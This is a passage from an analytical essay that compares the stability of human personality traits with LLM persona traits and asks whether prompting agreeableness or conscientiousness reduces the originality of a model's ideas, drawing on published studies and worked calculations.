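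The contrast is only partial, because developers build the character partly from what the model had already learned before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed Gemma's role-play answers to the version without post-training, they found nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained model. Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default and says it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Parents also try to shape their children's characters, and Marks and colleagues compare post-training to bringing up a child. In their example, a child learns to bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when the praise is for playing a bully in a school play.

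A more basic reply, which seems right, is that a disposition can be real whatever its origin. The usual definition of a trait does not include its cause. A man who became cautious after a car crash is cautious, and he would be just as cautious if a therapist had taught him to be. To find out whether an assistant is agreeable, one has to examine how it behaves across many conversations and whether its trait scores hold up under neutral prompts. The developer's intentions are a poor substitute for this evidence, because training can fail to achieve them.

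The origin of a disposition does affect what one can infer from it. A correlation between traits in one sample of people is some guide to the next sample, because nobody chooses which traits occur together in people. Developers, however, can aim for combinations that are rare in people. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories to the training text about AI systems with unusual traits, such as being comfortable with being switched off. Descriptions alone can have a strong effect. One team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

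A developer could use the same method to describe an assistant that is both obedient and full of odd ideas. So if today's agreeable assistants turned out to be unoriginal, this might reflect what their developers chose to train rather than a link between agreeableness and originality. Post-training could also narrow a model's range of ideas without changing any trait.

Even if the default character has a temperament in the full sense, it has only one usual level of agreeableness and one usual level of originality, and a single pair of values cannot show a trade-off. To test for one, researchers would need several versions of the same model whose post-training differed only in how strongly it rewarded compliance. They could then ask each version, without a persona prompt, to list uses for a brick, and see whether the more compliant versions gave fewer rare answers.

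## How stable traits are in people and in models

Whether a model has traits depends partly on what counts as lasting. Many people think human personality is fixed and a model's persona is easily changed, but they are often comparing a person's questionnaire scores over several years with a model's behaviour after a new prompt. If people were also judged by how they act when given a role, a friend playing Othello would seem just as changeable. A fairer comparison would measure the same kind of stability in both people and models: whether they keep their rank relative to others over years, how much they vary from moment to moment, or how far they change on instruction.

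### Keeping one's rank over the years

Psychologists test whether traits last by giving the same people a questionnaire twice and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation, called rank-order stability, is high if the most agreeable people at the first test are still the most agreeable at the second, even if everyone has become more agreeable.

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, collected 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies and estimated stability over 6.7 years at each age. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the chance that whichever of two people scored higher on the first test also scores higher on the second, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

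| Stage of life | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that the higher scorer stays higher |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| Age 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Ages 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 77% |

People's rankings on a trait become more stable with age but do not become fixed. Some of the movement is measurement error, because even an unchanged person answers a questionnaire slightly differently the second time. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a later meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, found that narrow components of traits were less stable than the broad traits. Compliance is a narrow component of agreeableness, so a manager who hires for compliance may be selecting a less stable quality than agreeableness as a whole.

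A group's average trait scores can also change considerably while its members partly keep their rank order. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations and their average conscientiousness fell by 0.25. The correlations between first-year and sixth-year scores were 0.50 for agreeableness and 0.58 for conscientiousness, about what would be expected for students from Roberts and DelVecchio's figures.

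How people rank relative to one another on a trait may change greatly over a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of pupils with ratings of the same people 63 years later. The estimated stability was 0.22 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for originality, and neither was reliably different from zero. These figures probably underestimate stability, because the teachers and the later raters saw people in very different settings.

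For *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents expected the Big Five to change less than nearly all the others. But in data on 166,971 people in four countries, average levels of the Big Five changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more.

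Wright and colleagues think the mistake comes partly from misreading heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Personality traits are moderately heritable, but this does not limit how far a person can change. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose over several generations as diets improved. Heritability does not apply to copies of a single model, because they all have the same weights and so have no inherited differences.

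Nobody can yet run the 6.7-year test on a chatbot, since ChatGPT is less than four years old. The result would also be uninformative, because a stored copy of a model's weights does not change and would give the same scores in 2033 as today, apart from chance.

The nearest equivalent in models is whether the characters a model plays keep their ranks from one conversation to the next. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play a set of characters, take part in conversations on different topics and then fill in a questionnaire about personal values. If the ranks were stable, the character who valued conformity most after one conversation would also value it most after another. In every model, the ranks were less stable than people's are, even though the researchers thought the comparison favoured the models. In a test of only Mixtral 8x7B, the most stable model, the ranks became less stable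 as conversations grew longer. These results are weak evidence about today's systems, because the models tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date.

### One person from hour to hour

A person may keep the same rank on a trait for years and still behave differently over the course of a day. Psychologists study this with experience sampling, in which participants report their recent behaviour several times a day. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people used trait adjectives to rate their behaviour over the previous half hour. Individuals varied more over time than they differed from one another. The typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits, yet people's questionnaire scores still predicted their average behaviour.

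In 2001 Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, which explains how both can be true. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* explains that a state has the same content as a trait but lasts for less time. An agreeable woman has agreeable and disagreeable hours like everyone else, but she is more agreeable on average.

*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports data from more than 900 people over six days. Differences between people accounted for only 26% of the variation in momentary agreeableness and 16% in momentary extraversion. The rest was variation within individuals. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a similar range for the share due to differences between people, 18% to 33% across the Big Five.

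Averaging explains how such changeable behaviour can produce a stable trait. Let s be the share of variation that lies between people. If researchers take two separate sets of n moments from each person and average each set, the expected correlation between the two averages is:

correlation = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

| Moments in each average | Agreeableness (s = 0.26) | Extraversion (s = 0.16) |
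|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The formula assumes that a person's behaviour varies independently from moment to moment around an average, which is only roughly true, since a bad mood can last all day. But it shows why you can learn a lot about how agreeable an applicant is from a month of lunches with her but little from one. It also supports the earlier point about the talkative woman at the funeral, so variation in a model's behaviour is not enough to show that the model has no traits.

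### One model from answer to answer

The simplest way to test a model's stability is to repeat the same input. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Claude Sonnet 4. Under neutral conditions, five repetitions produced nearly the same scores. GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.7 out of 60 for conscientiousness and 44.0 for agreeableness.

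Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, ran a much larger test. They gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whose symptoms somewhat resemble low conscientiousness. Each model described a workday in the first person and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then acted as observers and rated all the descriptions, including their own, without seeing the persona prompts. The researchers wrote each persona in three equivalent ways and ran each version 50 times. They split the variation in scores as follows:

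| Source of variation | Model's own answers | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Which model played it | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the persona prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Differences between repeated conversations | 6.8% | 7.2% |

By this measure a persona is very repeatable. Observers' ratings are more convincing here than self-ratings. The three models' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 descriptions. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found similar steadiness in simulated patients. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs produced the same score.

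The 7% figure would be larger if the personas were less extreme. If they had been only a third as far apart, the variation due to persona would fall to a ninth, from 92.3 units to about 10.3. If the variation between repeated conversations stayed at 6.8 units, it would make up about 38% of the new total of 17.9. Chance would therefore matter more to a developer who wants a slightly more compliant assistant than it did in this experiment.

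We can't conclude from the 90% for personas and the 26% for people that models have more stable characters, because only the human figure includes the effect of changing situations. The people reported on themselves while eating, working and arguing with their families, whereas each model did the same task 50 times.

Small changes to a question affect a model's answers more than repeating the question does. Lin describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that when models answered multiple-choice questions in an assigned persona, the prompt's format affected their answers more than random sampling did, and that the choice of format could lead researchers to entirely different conclusions about personas.

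Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, examined whether a model becomes more consistent if it can see its earlier answers. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either with each item in a new conversation or with all items in one. They ran each version three times, changing one feature of the test at a time, and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

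| What changed between runs | Each item in a new conversation | Earlier answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 92% |
| Sampling temperature | 41% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer options | 12% | 70% |
| Order of the answer options | 12% | 59% |

A model that chose at random among the five options would give the same answer in all three runs on 4% of items, so 12% is very poor. Keeping the earlier answers helped because the model could use them as examples of how to respond, but it also changed the scores, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Similarly, a job applicant who has just called himself tidy is unlikely to admit later to a messy desk, so his answers agree with one another without being more accurate.

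The largest study of this problem, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), suggests instead that models' trait scores are unstable. It collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion weights. It used standard questionnaires and others adapted for language models, and varied the personas and the use of reasoning. Bin Tareaf cites it as evidence that scores are unstable when researchers paraphrase the items, reorder them or add conversation history. In an earlier paper by Tosato's group, *Personality at Scale* (2024), keeping the chat history made answers more variable, except in large models that received one question at a time, where it made them steadier.

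That exception may explain why the two sets of results differ. Sandhan and colleagues asked one question at a time and kept the questions in the same order across the three runs, so each run built up a similar history. When the order changes, each run starts with different answers, which can shift the later ones in different ways. *LLMs and Personalities* reports that shuffling the questions caused substantial variability. Sandhan and colleagues also found that order mattered a good deal for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but not for the GPT models.

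Model size probably matters too. *Personality at Scale* found that larger models had steadier traits when they answered as an assistant, and in Sandhan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gained least from its own earlier answers. The effect of a model's age is harder to separate from differences in study design. Sandhan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three Llama 3 models, all now several generations old. In December 2025, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these were recent then, but by October 2026 none was its developer's leading model. The newer models looked steadier, but their test was also easier because the questionnaire's wording never changed.

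*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that a model's personality is a shifting distribution rather than a fixed set of traits, because its scores are volatile when tests are repeated. Fleeson describes human traits as distributions too, so this does not distinguish models from people. Stability depends on whether the distribution's centre moves. The neutral tests suggest that the centre of a model's default character stays in place as long as the questions keep the same form.

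#### Randomness and circumstances

Developers often raise a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, to get more varied ideas. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item questionnaire to six small open models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, MythoMax L2 13B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B and StripedHyena 7B. Newer models have since overtaken them. At higher temperatures, the models tended to score lower on neuroticism (a correlation of -0.59) and higher on extraversion (0.50). The correlations with agreeableness (-0.19), conscientiousness (0.16) and openness (0.02) were not significant.

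This is thin evidence that raising the temperature leaves compliance intact, because each model answered each item only once at each temperature and the analysis pooled all six models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out. At very high temperatures, a model also picks its answers almost at random, which moves every trait score towards the middle of the scale without any change of character.

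Yu and colleagues told models that they were in a bar, at home or at work, or that they had just married, divorced or lost a job, and compared the new trait scores with the neutral ones. In the places where conscientiousness fell in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, it typically fell by only about 2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in some places, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained more than 7 points in the bar.

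Yu and colleagues also compared these shifts with data on people in the same kinds of place. The average coefficients were 0.32 to 0.80 for people and 0.02 to 0.08 for models, which suggests that models respond less to their surroundings. But these coefficients are hard to reconcile with shifts of 7 to 10 points, so the human and model figures may be on different scales. The people had also chosen to go to a bar, whereas the models were only told they were in one.

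The most dramatic result came from AutoGen, a software framework that turns a language model into an agent. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, whose own score typically fell by only about 2 points. Both used the same weights, so the instability must have come from the instructions and software around them. A company that measures a model's conscientiousness before building an agent on it may therefore learn little about how conscientious the agent will be.

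### Over a long conversation

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also held 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, in which a neutral partner asked simple questions. They measured the persona after turns 6, 12 and 18. The models' answers to the questionnaire hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18, and those of the moderate persona fell by 2.4. Ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell most for GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6.

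A likely explanation is that the persona prompt was still in the input, so the model could describe the character accurately when asked, but the prompt made up a shrinking share of that input as the neutral conversation grew longer. Some of the decline may also be noise in the ratings, because the three rating models agreed less at turn 18 than at turn 6.

Personas don't always fade. After the simulated patients with eating disorders went through nine neutral exchanges, severity scores rose for four of the five models. In their work on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues found that the subject of a conversation can also draw a model away from its default character. These changes make originality harder to study, because an agreeable persona that gives dull uses for a brick in its first reply may give duller or less dull ones an hour later, and a questionnaire might not reveal that the persona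 had changed.

People's behavior also drifts within a conversation. A dinner guest who is stiff on arrival may be telling jokes by dessert, and will remember that evening on the next visit. But a model that starts a new conversation with only its original prompt has no record of the last one, so its behavior starts again from the same point.

### Changing on instruction

People can change their behaviour when asked. A shy manager, for example, can be outgoing for the length of a client dinner. Changing the underlying trait is harder, although Wright and colleagues call the early evidence that targeted programmes can do it promising.

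A persona prompt works quickly. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment, changing the prompt from the low to the high persona raised the average questionnaire score from 1.2 to 29.0 out of 36. Observers' ratings rose less, from 0.4 to 20.0, so the models' descriptions of themselves changed more than their writing did. With no persona, the models rated themselves 14.7 on average, while observers rated their writing at only 2.2. People's descriptions of themselves are usually more reliable. *Personality Genomics* reports that ratings by friends and family tend to give results similar to a person's own.

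How well a trait instruction works also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, hold 1,080 conversations in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Each prompt described the model as high in one Big Five trait or mentioned no trait. It also made the model a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the model's personality from its side of the conversation. For the English conversations, the table shows roughly how much of the variation in each judged trait came from each part of the prompt. Combinations of these parts and chance account for the rest.

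| Judged trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the two traits closest to compliance, style mattered far more than naming the trait. When no trait was named, a rational style made the chat partner seem more conscientious and less open, and an emotional style made it seem more agreeable and less conscientious. The model also seemed less open as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner. A developer who asks a shop's chatbot for a businesslike tone could therefore make it seem more dutiful and less imaginative without mentioning either quality.

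This would look like the human trade-off, but it could have a much simpler cause. Someone selling a washing machine has little reason to speculate about art, however open she is, so a judge that sees only the conversation cannot tell whether she lacks curiosity or had no chance to show it.

The low figures for trait instructions may understate how much effect such instructions can have. Nagao and colleagues asked only for high levels of a trait, and default characters tend to be agreeable and conscientious already, which leaves little room for those scores to rise. Serapio-García and colleagues found a much closer match between instructions and scores, but they used the full range of levels and relied mainly on questionnaires. The figures are also uncertain because ratings can vary with the judge. When a second model rated the same English conversations, the two sets of ratings correlated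 at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness.

When a prompt gives a model a description of a person, that description can predict the model's answers better than the person's own. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared survey answers from real people with answers from models given descriptions of those people. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in the people's answers, but about 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Two simulated nurses of the same age from the same town will therefore tend to give more similar answers than two real ones would.

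A model may leave out the individual differences that keep human correlations low. At a correlation of -0.10, agreeableness would explain only 1% of the differences in originality between people, and other factors would explain the rest. A model that works mainly from the word "agreeable" has few of those factors to draw on, so any link it has learned between agreeableness and originality could be much stronger than it is in people.

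### Differences of degree and of kind

Several of the differences between people and models are matters of degree. Both vary with their circumstances and can act out of character on request, but their average behavior can still be stable. Models are much more sensitive to the form of a question, though survey researchers have found that people also answer differently when the wording or order of questions changes. Models may become less sensitive to this as they improve.

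The differences in kind arise because a person has one continuous history, while a chatbot can start each conversation from the same point. The medical students who became more agreeable carried each year's changes into the next, and they couldn't return to their first year to develop differently. Some systems store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the input, which gives the chatbot something like a history, but the user or developer can delete the notes.

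A model can also have several temperaments at the same time, because one set of weights can play a considerate nurse and a rude landlord at once. A person may be patient with her children in the morning and short with a colleague in the afternoon, but her temperament varies only from one moment to another. Rank-order stability assumes that each individual has one score at each time. A model has a score only for a particular prompt, so researchers who want to rank models must first fix the prompt.

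In Fleeson's account, a person's average agreeableness is an average over the situations of their own life. A chatbot has no comparable set of situations. One company may use it to handle complaints and another to write crime fiction, and the average over all its conversations describes neither use. A claim that an assistant is agreeable therefore needs to specify the kinds of conversation it covers.

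How people rank on a trait shifts gradually over the long term, and a woman of 60 is still recognisably the person she was at 53. A model's dispositions stay the same until the developer replaces its weights, perhaps after a few months. The new model may differ sharply even if the product keeps its name, so a developer who tested the old version for compliance and originality would have to test the new one again.

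Given these differences, premise 2 is only partly true. Under neutral prompts, a particular model's default character gets repeatable scores for as long as the model's weights stay the same. Traits must also vary between individuals, and Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found significant differences between their six models on every Big Five trait except neuroticism. But the scores depend so much on the form of the test that two researchers using different questionnaires could disagree about which of two models is more conscientious. The premise also fails for "the model" in general, because the characters it can play differ in how agreeable they are.

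Because a model can be reset and copied, researchers can also run an experiment on it that they cannot run on people. If Anna took the brick test twice, once as usual and once after being asked to be more agreeable, she would remember her first list while writing the second. If different people took the two versions, they would differ in many ways besides the instruction. With a model, a researcher can start 500 conversations with the same weights, add an agreeable persona to half of them, and compare the originality of the two sets of answers without either problem.

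## Whether prompting a trait changes how original a model's answers are

If the human trade-off carries over to language models, telling a model to be agreeable should make its ideas more ordinary. This requires the model to take on the trait, act on it in tasks the prompt does not mention, and think of fewer unusual ideas as a result. Researchers have tested each step, and the effects become weaker and less consistent from one to the next.

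### From the prompt to the trait score

Many persona prompts list adjectives that nearly supply the answers to a personality questionnaire. Kao and Volkova (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, avoided this by naming only a trait and a level, as in "You have low agreeableness." The model then had to work out for itself how such a person would answer an item like "Insult people". Kao and Volkova gave six models a 50-item questionnaire 100 times for each trait and level, which made 6,000 runs. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the two traits closest to compliance:

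| Model | Agreeableness (low prompt / high prompt) | Conscientiousness (low prompt / high prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.21 / 5.00 | 1.00 / 5.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.33 / 5.00 | 1.88 / 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.83 / 4.42 | 2.15 / 4.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 2.14 / 5.00 | 1.41 / 5.00 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.16 / 4.89 | 1.66 / 4.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.39 / 4.77 | 3.36 / 4.58 |

All six models followed the prompts for high trait levels. The prompts for low levels worked well on GPT-4o Mini but not on Claude 3 Haiku, whose scores stayed above the midpoint of the scale on both traits. Some models departed from the prompts only on particular items. Gemma 2, for example, averaged 1.33 under the low-agreeableness prompt but never agreed in 100 runs that it insults people. Kao and Volkova think such results reflect a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

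If a prompt barely changes a model's trait scores, the model's trade-off will seem smaller than it is. Suppose each additional point of agreeableness lowers any model's originality score by 0.1 points. GPT-4o Mini's agreeableness scores differed by 3.79 points between the two prompts, so its originality scores would differ by 0.38. Claude 3 Haiku's agreeableness scores differed by only 1.38 points, so its originality scores would differ by 0.14. A researcher who did not check the trait scores could wrongly conclude that Claude had a weaker trade-off.

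Comparing high with low levels also does not quite answer the developer's question, because models are already agreeable. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, summarises a study by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Before the researchers assigned any personality, all three models scored higher than the average person on self-ratings of agreeableness and conscientiousness. Telling a model to be compliant can therefore raise these scores only a little. Most of the gap between a high and a low prompt comes from making the model disagreeable, which few developers want to do.

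### From the score to behaviour

A trait score is based on what a model writes about itself. To test whether a persona also changes behaviour, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models an agreeable persona and measured their sycophancy with a test adapted from the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Each model answered a moral dilemma that had no correct answer, then saw it again after a user had stated the opposite opinion. The researchers recorded whether the model switched sides. Since agreeableness includes going along with others, a model with an agreeable persona should switch more often.

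The persona changed the model's questionnaire scores far more clearly than its behaviour. Han and colleagues tested how well each score predicted whether a conversation included the persona. When self-rated agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the persona was present were about 50 times as high. For the same increase in sycophancy, the odds were only 1.03 times as high, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The researchers tried three ways of writing the persona, and the strongest result for sycophancy was an increase in the odds to only about 1.4 times as high.

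Trait scores also predicted behaviour poorly when the models had only ordinary system prompts. Across tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, about 24% of the links between a trait score and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, so model size may partly explain the poor results. Han and colleagues did not test models that reason before they answer.

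One of their questionnaire results does resemble the trade-off. A persona with strong self-control made the models rate themselves as much more conscientious, but also as less open and less agreeable. The models apparently associated discipline with being less open, although the prompt was about self-control. But this result only shows how the models described themselves, and the same experiments give good reason not to assume that they would behave accordingly.

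#### When the prompt names the behaviour

Sakai and colleagues found a much clearer effect on behaviour. Their models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The researchers set one trait at a time to its highest or lowest level. According to Hedrih, agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in all three models, and the other traits made little difference.

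This agrees with some research on people. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated version of the game. But a model's cooperation may show only that it followed instructions. In *Prompts used in the experiments*, an appendix that sets out the same three-stage design, the description for the highest level of agreeableness includes "highly cooperative and trusting", and the one for the lowest level includes "highly competitive and skeptical". The model then chooses between options labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect".

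The difference between the two studies makes sense if a persona prompt reliably changes the behaviour it describes, but not other behaviour that accompanies the trait in people. Lin's account of the obedience experiments fits this explanation, since highly agreeable personas were considerate of the learner but did not go along with the experimenter. If the explanation is right, an agreeable prompt that doesn't mention new ideas should have little effect on originality.

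The wording of a trait prompt can also encourage originality by accident. The same appendix describes an agent with very low conscientiousness as "highly spontaneous and flexible", and one with very high conscientiousness as preferring "structured and systematic approaches". Fitz and colleagues instead used adjectives such as "messy" and "lazy" for the low level. Asked for uses for a brick, a model told to be spontaneous might list strange ones, while a model told to be lazy might stop after "build a wall", so two researchers could both lower conscientiousness and get opposite effects on originality.

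Fitz and colleagues also found that a trait's effect depends on the traits that accompany it. When they combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism in one persona, scores on a test of everyday morality fell 26.4 percentage points below the model's usual score in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points below it in Llama 3 70B. General knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points, even though low conscientiousness alone had reduced them substantially. A plausible explanation is that the combined prompt suggested an unpleasant character rather than a lazy one. If the low-conscientiousness prompt simply made a model careless, making it disagreeable and anxious as well should not have restored its general knowledge scores.

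### Originality across 32 personas

Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Personality*, tested originality directly. They created 32 personas by setting each of the Big Five traits to high or low in every combination, and wrote the prompts from questionnaire items. A highly agreeable persona would "Respect authority" and "Feel others' emotions", while a disagreeable one would "Insult people". A highly conscientious persona would "Like order" and "Keep things tidy", while one low in conscientiousness would "Waste my time".

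This design has two advantages over studies of people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to occur together in people, which makes their effects hard to separate, but here half of the agreeable personas were conscientious and half were not. All 32 personas also ran on the same model, GLM-4-Flash, so a consistent difference between them must come from the prompt.

Each persona completed four kinds of creative task:

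- Alternative uses: suggest unusual uses for an everyday object, as in the brick test.
- Instances: list things that fit a given description.
- Similarities: find ways in which two things are alike.
- Scientific: give inventive answers to questions about science.

GPT-4o Mini then rated the originality of each response from 1, for a mundane idea, to 10, for an extraordinarily rare one.

On the alternative uses task, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated negatively with originality, as the trade-off predicts. On the other three tasks, both correlated positively with it. Openness correlated positively with originality overall, which Duan and colleagues note is also true of people. They conclude that the effects of agreeableness and conscientiousness depend on the task.

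#### How large the differences are

The persona made only a small difference to the originality scores. The middle columns of the table below show how much the average score varied across the 32 personas and how much scores varied between responses from a typical persona. The last column gives the estimated share of the total variation that came from the choice of persona.

| Task | Lowest and highest persona average | Standard deviation between personas | Standard deviation within a persona | Share due to persona |
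|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 6.12 and 6.80 | 0.17 | 1.1 | about 2% |
| Instances | 3.33 and 4.24 | 0.22 | 1.0 | about 5% |
| Scientific | 4.27 and 5.08 | 0.22 | 1.0 | about 4% |
| Similarities | 3.48 and 4.92 | 0.28 | 1.1 | about 6% |

These shares are for all five traits together and are probably a little too high, because chance also makes the averages differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random response from the most original persona on alternative uses will be more original than one from the least original persona about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Even the most and least original of the 32 personas are therefore hard to tell apart in a single conversation.

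Some of the variation within a persona probably comes from the questions, since it may be easier to think of strange uses for a brick than for a newspaper. Such differences would average out over the thousands of questions a company asks its chatbot, so a small but consistent loss of originality could still matter to the company.

The next table compares four pairs of personas that differ in only one trait, which makes that trait's effect clearer. A positive number means the persona with the higher level of the trait was more original. The personas in both pairs that differ in agreeableness are anxious and conscientious, and those in both pairs that differ in conscientiousness are agreeable and extraverted.

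| Task | Agreeableness, introverted and open pair | Agreeableness, extraverted and less open pair | Conscientiousness, anxious and less open pair | Conscientiousness, calm and open pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | -0.04 | 0.06 | -0.24 | -0.14 |
| Instances | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Scientific | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Similarities | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.01 | -0.09 |

These pairs are only examples, and single comparisons are imprecise. If each average came from 100 responses, two personas would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be statistically significant. Only three of the 16 differences are that large, and in all three the more agreeable persona was more original. Averaging over all 16 pairs for a trait would lower the threshold to less than 0.1, so the smaller effects that Duan and colleagues report could still be real.

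On the task most like the brick test, conscientiousness seems to affect GLM-4-Flash's originality more than agreeableness does. In these pairs, conscientiousness lowered originality by 0.14 and 0.24 points, or roughly an eighth and a fifth of the spread among one persona's responses, while agreeableness made almost no difference. Studies of people, if anything, suggest the reverse, so if the model was imitating people, it did not reproduce what psychologists have measured.

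Duan and colleagues suggest that conscientious personas focus too much on detail, which limits divergent thinking. These personas did tend to give more detailed answers on all four tasks. But detail cannot be the whole explanation, because conscientiousness correlated positively with originality on the other three tasks. The content of the prompt may matter more. A model that has just read "Keep things tidy" may suggest a sensible but common use for the brick, such as a bookend.

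### Personas that do not try

The positive correlations on the other three tasks may have little to do with originality. Duan and colleagues observed that, on tests with fixed answers, disagreeable personas tended to resist answering questions and avoid thinking hard. In their examples of the personas' behaviour, disagreeable personas also often had a negative attitude, and careless ones were more likely to give up. An empty or grudging response will earn a low originality score even if the persona could have produced original ideas.

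Suppose that an agreeable persona and a disagreeable persona both score 5.0 for originality when they answer properly, but the disagreeable one refuses 10% of the questions and scores 1 for each refusal. Its average is then 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Refusals alone would make the agreeable persona appear 0.4 points more original, which is about as large as the largest differences in the pairs above.

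Refusals could even hide a real trade-off. If the disagreeable persona scored 5.2 whenever it answered, its ideas would be more original than the agreeable persona's. But the same refusals would lower its average to 4.78, below the agreeable persona's 5.0.

The published averages are consistent with this explanation, particularly on the instances task. The least original persona on that task, which averaged 3.33 for originality, also gave the fewest answers (about 13 per question, compared with 26 for the most productive persona), covered the fewest categories and provided the least detail. A persona that tried hard but had conventional ideas would more likely resemble Ben, who listed ten ordinary things to build with a brick. On the scientific and similarities tasks, the persona with the least detailed answers was also the least original or tied for least original.

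On the alternative uses task, by contrast, the least original persona gave more answers than any other, so it was almost certainly not refusing. Its low score seems more likely to come from a lack of unusual ideas, or from adding common ideas to a long list. This task, the one where the trade-off appeared, also showed the least sign of withheld effort. That fits the idea that poor effort by disagreeable and careless personas produced the positive correlations on the other tasks, but does not prove it, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

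Researchers could check whether agreeableness improved originality or only cooperation with the test by removing refusals and rating each remaining idea separately. If the positive correlations disappeared, agreeableness would have improved only cooperation. Developers would still want to prevent refusals, but there are easier ways to do that than making a chatbot more agreeable.

#### The judge and the model

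GPT-4o Mini judged each response as a whole, so its ratings do not directly measure how rare each idea is. If GLM-4-Flash suggests grinding bricks into pigment in every conversation, GPT-4o Mini can rate the idea highly every time, even though it is common for that model. In the human brick test, by contrast, Carla earns points for the pigment idea because nobody else in her group thinks of it.

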